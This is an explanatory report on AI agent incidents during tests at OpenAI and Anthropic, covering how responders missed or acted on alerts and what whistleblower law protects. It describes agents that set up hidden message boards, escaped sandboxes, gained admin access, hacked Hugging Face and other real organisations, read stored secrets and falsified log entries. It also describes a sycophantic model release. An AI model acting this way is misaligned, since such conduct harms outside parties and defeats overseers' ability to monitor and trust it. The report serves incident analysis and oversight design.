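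OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, describes when alerts went off and how responders acted on them. These responders were much better placed than most maintenance staff because their employer made the model, ran the servers and kept the logs. If they struggled, an engineer who rents a model from another company would probably struggle more.

### What a team saw in May

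OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sealed-off computer environments, where many of them fetch software from a shared store called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file for its task left a note in the store asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became an unsanctioned message board. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet, which they weren't supposed to be able to do.

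At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The report doesn't name the team or record whom the team told, so it is unclear whether anyone who could stop the training run heard about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts what the team saw among the signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

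The team noticed fairly quickly, about two weeks after the first note. But a note asking for a missing file could easily look like a curiosity, or a sign that somebody had set up the task badly. It was also unclear which team should handle it. A training team might see the message board as odd behaviour to correct in the next run, while a security team might treat it as a breach. OpenAI now concedes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

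The delay may have mattered because the agents were still learning. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model, which later did most of the hacking. The model had access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply in one of the training runs that produced the model. Closing the message board in May would have given the new model less opportunity to learn this habit, although OpenAI thinks the habit also grew out of training agents to work together in approved ways.

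Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees had emailed top executives a more general warning months before the incident. They were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say no new safeguards followed. According to Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, a spokesperson responded that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them.

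The newspaper saw the emails, but the two employees are anonymous and the story doesn't describe their jobs. It is also unclear from the story whether the monitoring they wanted would have caught the message board. The case still shows that a concern can reach the people with the most authority and change nothing, a problem that a better reporting channel would not have fixed.

### The advice of 27 June

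On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing machines inside its research network.

The on-call responders traced the probing to the ExploitGym run. They also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Then they advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

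The responders noticed the problem and interpreted most of it correctly. They apparently didn't know about the administrator's powers, because OpenAI first mentions evidence of those on 5 July. But they knew that the agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them and moving around a network they had no legitimate reason to be on.

OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One likely reason is that a hacking test is bound to produce signs of hacking, so an alert about it is easy to explain away. The responders needed to ask whether the hacking had stayed inside the test, and their findings suggested it hadn't. Normalization of deviance may also have contributed, since a team had seen the message board a month earlier and nothing terrible had followed. But this explanation is weaker, because there is no evidence that the June responders knew about the May sighting.

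It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the run. The word "advised" suggests that the decision belonged to somebody else, perhaps the researchers running the test. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end such work, which implies that staff had reason to be unsure. Stopping would have been less disruptive than halting a company's refunds, because no customer depended on the run and OpenAI could have repeated it later. The main effect would have been a delay, which executives had already told two employees they wanted to avoid.

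### The outage and the restart

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage late on 4 July. An alert went off on 5 July, and while restoring the service, responders found a user account and programs that shouldn't have been there. They concluded that somebody had gained administrator control, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, on 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

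By the usual standards of on-call work, this was a good response. The responders restarted the server and also found and closed the hole that the agents had used. But they fixed only the software, and the agents still had the same reasons to attack it. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When the tests resumed, agents still faced tasks that they could pass only by cheating.

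The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later. On 8 July they also set up a new message board.

On-call responders identified the old message board on 27 June, more than a week before the rebuild. OpenAI says that at the time of the rebuild, the board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The responders' finding may have been in the notes on a closed alert, but it didn't reach those leaders before the tests resumed. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart.

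The clean-up may have made the board harder to see. Willison's timeline, which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, says the company deleted the agents' messages. The technical report says OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage, so investigators could presumably still have read the messages if they had looked there.

A leader who heard only about the outage would have asked whether Artifactory was safe to use again. If they had also known about the message board, they might have asked why agents on separate tasks were helping each other, and whether the agents would do it again on a repaired server. On-call engineers could make those questions more likely by attaching earlier alerts about the same agents to the restart request.

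### How OpenAI learned of the break-in

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's published timeline lists no alert by OpenAI itself from the restart until 19 July. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board by the end of 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

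Hugging Face noticed the attack first, cut the agents off on 13 July, and announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12.03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's own systems. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17.37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and created a new administrator account. Responders spent some of that time on a proper investigation, but the agents kept working during it.

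On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were the attacker.

For four days after its announcement, Hugging Face knew what the attack looked like but not whose agents were behind it. Meanwhile, some people at OpenAI knew that its agents had been getting onto the internet and leaving each other messages. Anyone who knew this and had read the announcement could have suspected a connection, much as Harry, the railway veteran, connected an alarm with a job from days before. But the people who knew about the messages may not have been the ones who contacted Hugging Face on 17 July.

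### How much outsiders could check

The account of the responders' decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which wrote it afterward. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But those signals look clearer in the report than they did at the time, because the report omits the hundreds of alerts that presumably came to nothing in the same weeks.

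Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They saw about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, which is a lot of access by industry standards. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact what they published. Their review also did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the incident, including the advice of 27 June and the decision to resume testing.

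There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR caught these agents making mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data, and could not rule out that they had misled it on purpose.

METR found that at least 96 of the records, or about 7%, contained falsified entries about what the agent had done. All the falsified entries it found were small and obvious tests, and OpenAI says no tampering it saw had reached the logs that its graders and monitors use. Even so, an engineer can't treat a log as independent evidence if the agent can change what goes into it. A safer way to check a refund is to compare the agent's log with a record the agent can't alter, such as the bank's record of the payment.

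### Runs that nobody had read

People at OpenAI saw some of the signs, but in three cases at Anthropic, nobody noticed any until the company went back through its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the test had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment. In six runs, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations.

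The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. Before then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them, nor had the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have read the records more thoroughly. This resembles the hiring system that Gaube and colleagues examined, where each of two overseers might leave a risk to the other.

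In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued anyway, so anyone who read the reasoning could have seen the warning signs. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The site's automatic security check removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it, and apparently nobody traced it back to a test of Claude.

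In the remaining incident, an internal research model concluded partway through that its target was real and stopped attacking it. Anthropic understandably finds this encouraging, though it warns against drawing conclusions from three cases. But its account doesn't mention the model alerting anyone. We would expect a person who realised they had broken into a stranger's computer to report it as well as stop. Developers could reasonably expect the same of an agent, and give it an easy way to report.

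Anthropic searched 141,006 runs to find these six, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 100 runs a day would need almost four years to finish. Anthropic's search took about a day because it knew to look for signs that Claude had reached the internet.

It knew this because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July. Anthropic started its review two days later. This is a rare case of one AI company's story helping another to find a fault, as the Canadian tip helped the copier technicians in São Paulo. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI has since been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the affected organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

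More attentive on-call staff would not have caught these failures, because no alarm rang and no customer complained. Someone needed to have the job of searching old records whenever another company reported a new kind of problem. Maintenance staff could do this well for their own service. For example, if another company reported that its refund agents had used a borrowed password, an engineer could search a few months of logs for the same behavior.

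### Testers who felt that a model was off

One well-known case did involve a product that customers were using. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes what went wrong.

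Before the release, automated tests of the update looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and none of the tests used to decide on the release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. Within about two days it was clear that something was wrong, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version. It later called the release the wrong decision.

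The testers, like the shuttle engineers the night before the Challenger launch, were worried but lacked the numbers to prove there was a problem. The favourable results were correct but measured other things. Users in a short trial may well prefer a model that flatters them, so their approval was weak evidence that the model didn't have this fault.

Testers' impressions aren't always right, and nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. A company that held back every release on a vague doubt would release very little. It is more practical to investigate the doubt by asking the testers for the conversations that bothered them and checking whether any existing test would have caught the problem. Support staff who think the refund agents' emails have begun to sound strange could start by saving five examples.

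All of these incidents except the sycophancy case happened in test environments, where OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off some of the safeguards that protect their products and asked the agents to hack something. The test incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's refund agent would do anything similar. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when it gave the models the instructions and software that come with Codex, its coding tool.

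The human mistakes in these incidents probably carry over better to other companies. Responders anywhere can explain away a true alert or repair a server without asking why it failed, and their notes can go unread.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI changed what on-call staff should do when they aren't sure. It has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning (chain of thought) to training and testing, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. When an AI monitor finds something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

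OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

The change gives responders a form of stop authority and makes stopping the default. This reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced, because the people who want to continue have to show that the alert was false. A tired engineer at three in the morning can justify stopping by saying they don't know whether the alert is real, without having to persuade a research team.

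If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, and the notification had taken the full 30 minutes, the teams would have had to pause the runs by 13.03, before the agents started reading the stored secrets at about 14.43. The alert came from a different monitoring tool, though, and might not have counted as severe.

The rule would be harder to apply to the June alert. The responders on 27 June confirmed the activity and judged that it could continue. Read literally, the rule would have required a pause, since they could not have shown that nothing was happening. But they might have called the alert a false alarm on the grounds that hacking is normal in a hacking test. OpenAI is still working out which behaviour calls for which response, and it would help to state that an alert about an agent acting outside its test is a true alarm, even when the test is about hacking.

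OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents' plans were very clear in their written reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying what these agents had written, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor raises. Suppose it wrongly raises a severe alert in one run out of 1,000. A test with 20,000 runs would then produce 20 false pages, and ten hours of work if each took the full half-hour.

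OpenAI also had more than a day's warning. Its on-call staff knew about the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, so earlier detection alone would not have been enough. The rule that staff are expected to pause work is probably the more valuable change, provided that managers don't penalise people for following it. OpenAI hasn't yet published how often staff have paused work under the rule, or how often they were right to.

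### Whom California's law protects

A responder who thinks a pause ended too early may want to escalate. In October 2026, three former employees accused OpenAI of firing them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and one was METR's technical contact. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and a research leader wrote in an internal memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Public evidence doesn't establish who is right. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

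California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, bars frontier developers, the companies that train these models, from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports of danger. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

OpenAI's on-call security responders could make a good case that this definition describes their job. A support worker or general systems engineer at the same company would have a harder time, even if they were the first to notice a problem. Contractors appear to fall outside the definition because it mentions only employees. The same is probably true of staff at an outside firm such as Irregular, whose test environment was involved in the Anthropic incidents. Late amendments to the bill narrowed the group of people it protects, according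 to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

As enacted, the law covers only reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the law itself. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control can count, but only on that scale. The team that saw agents' messages in May would have struggled to show reasonable cause to expect harm that large.

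To be protected by the law, the employee must also report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or covered colleague who can deal with the problem. METR and other outside evaluators aren't on that list.

The law requires the largest developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously and to send them monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report. This would suit maintenance staff well if it applied to more of them. The Swedish railway technicians had wanted this kind of feedback.

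Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. A stronger version might protect more people at companies like OpenAI, but the engineer who looks after the refund agents works for a company that only rents a model. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law to a manager or a public agency. It offers little protection to someone who has only noticed that the agents are behaving strangely.
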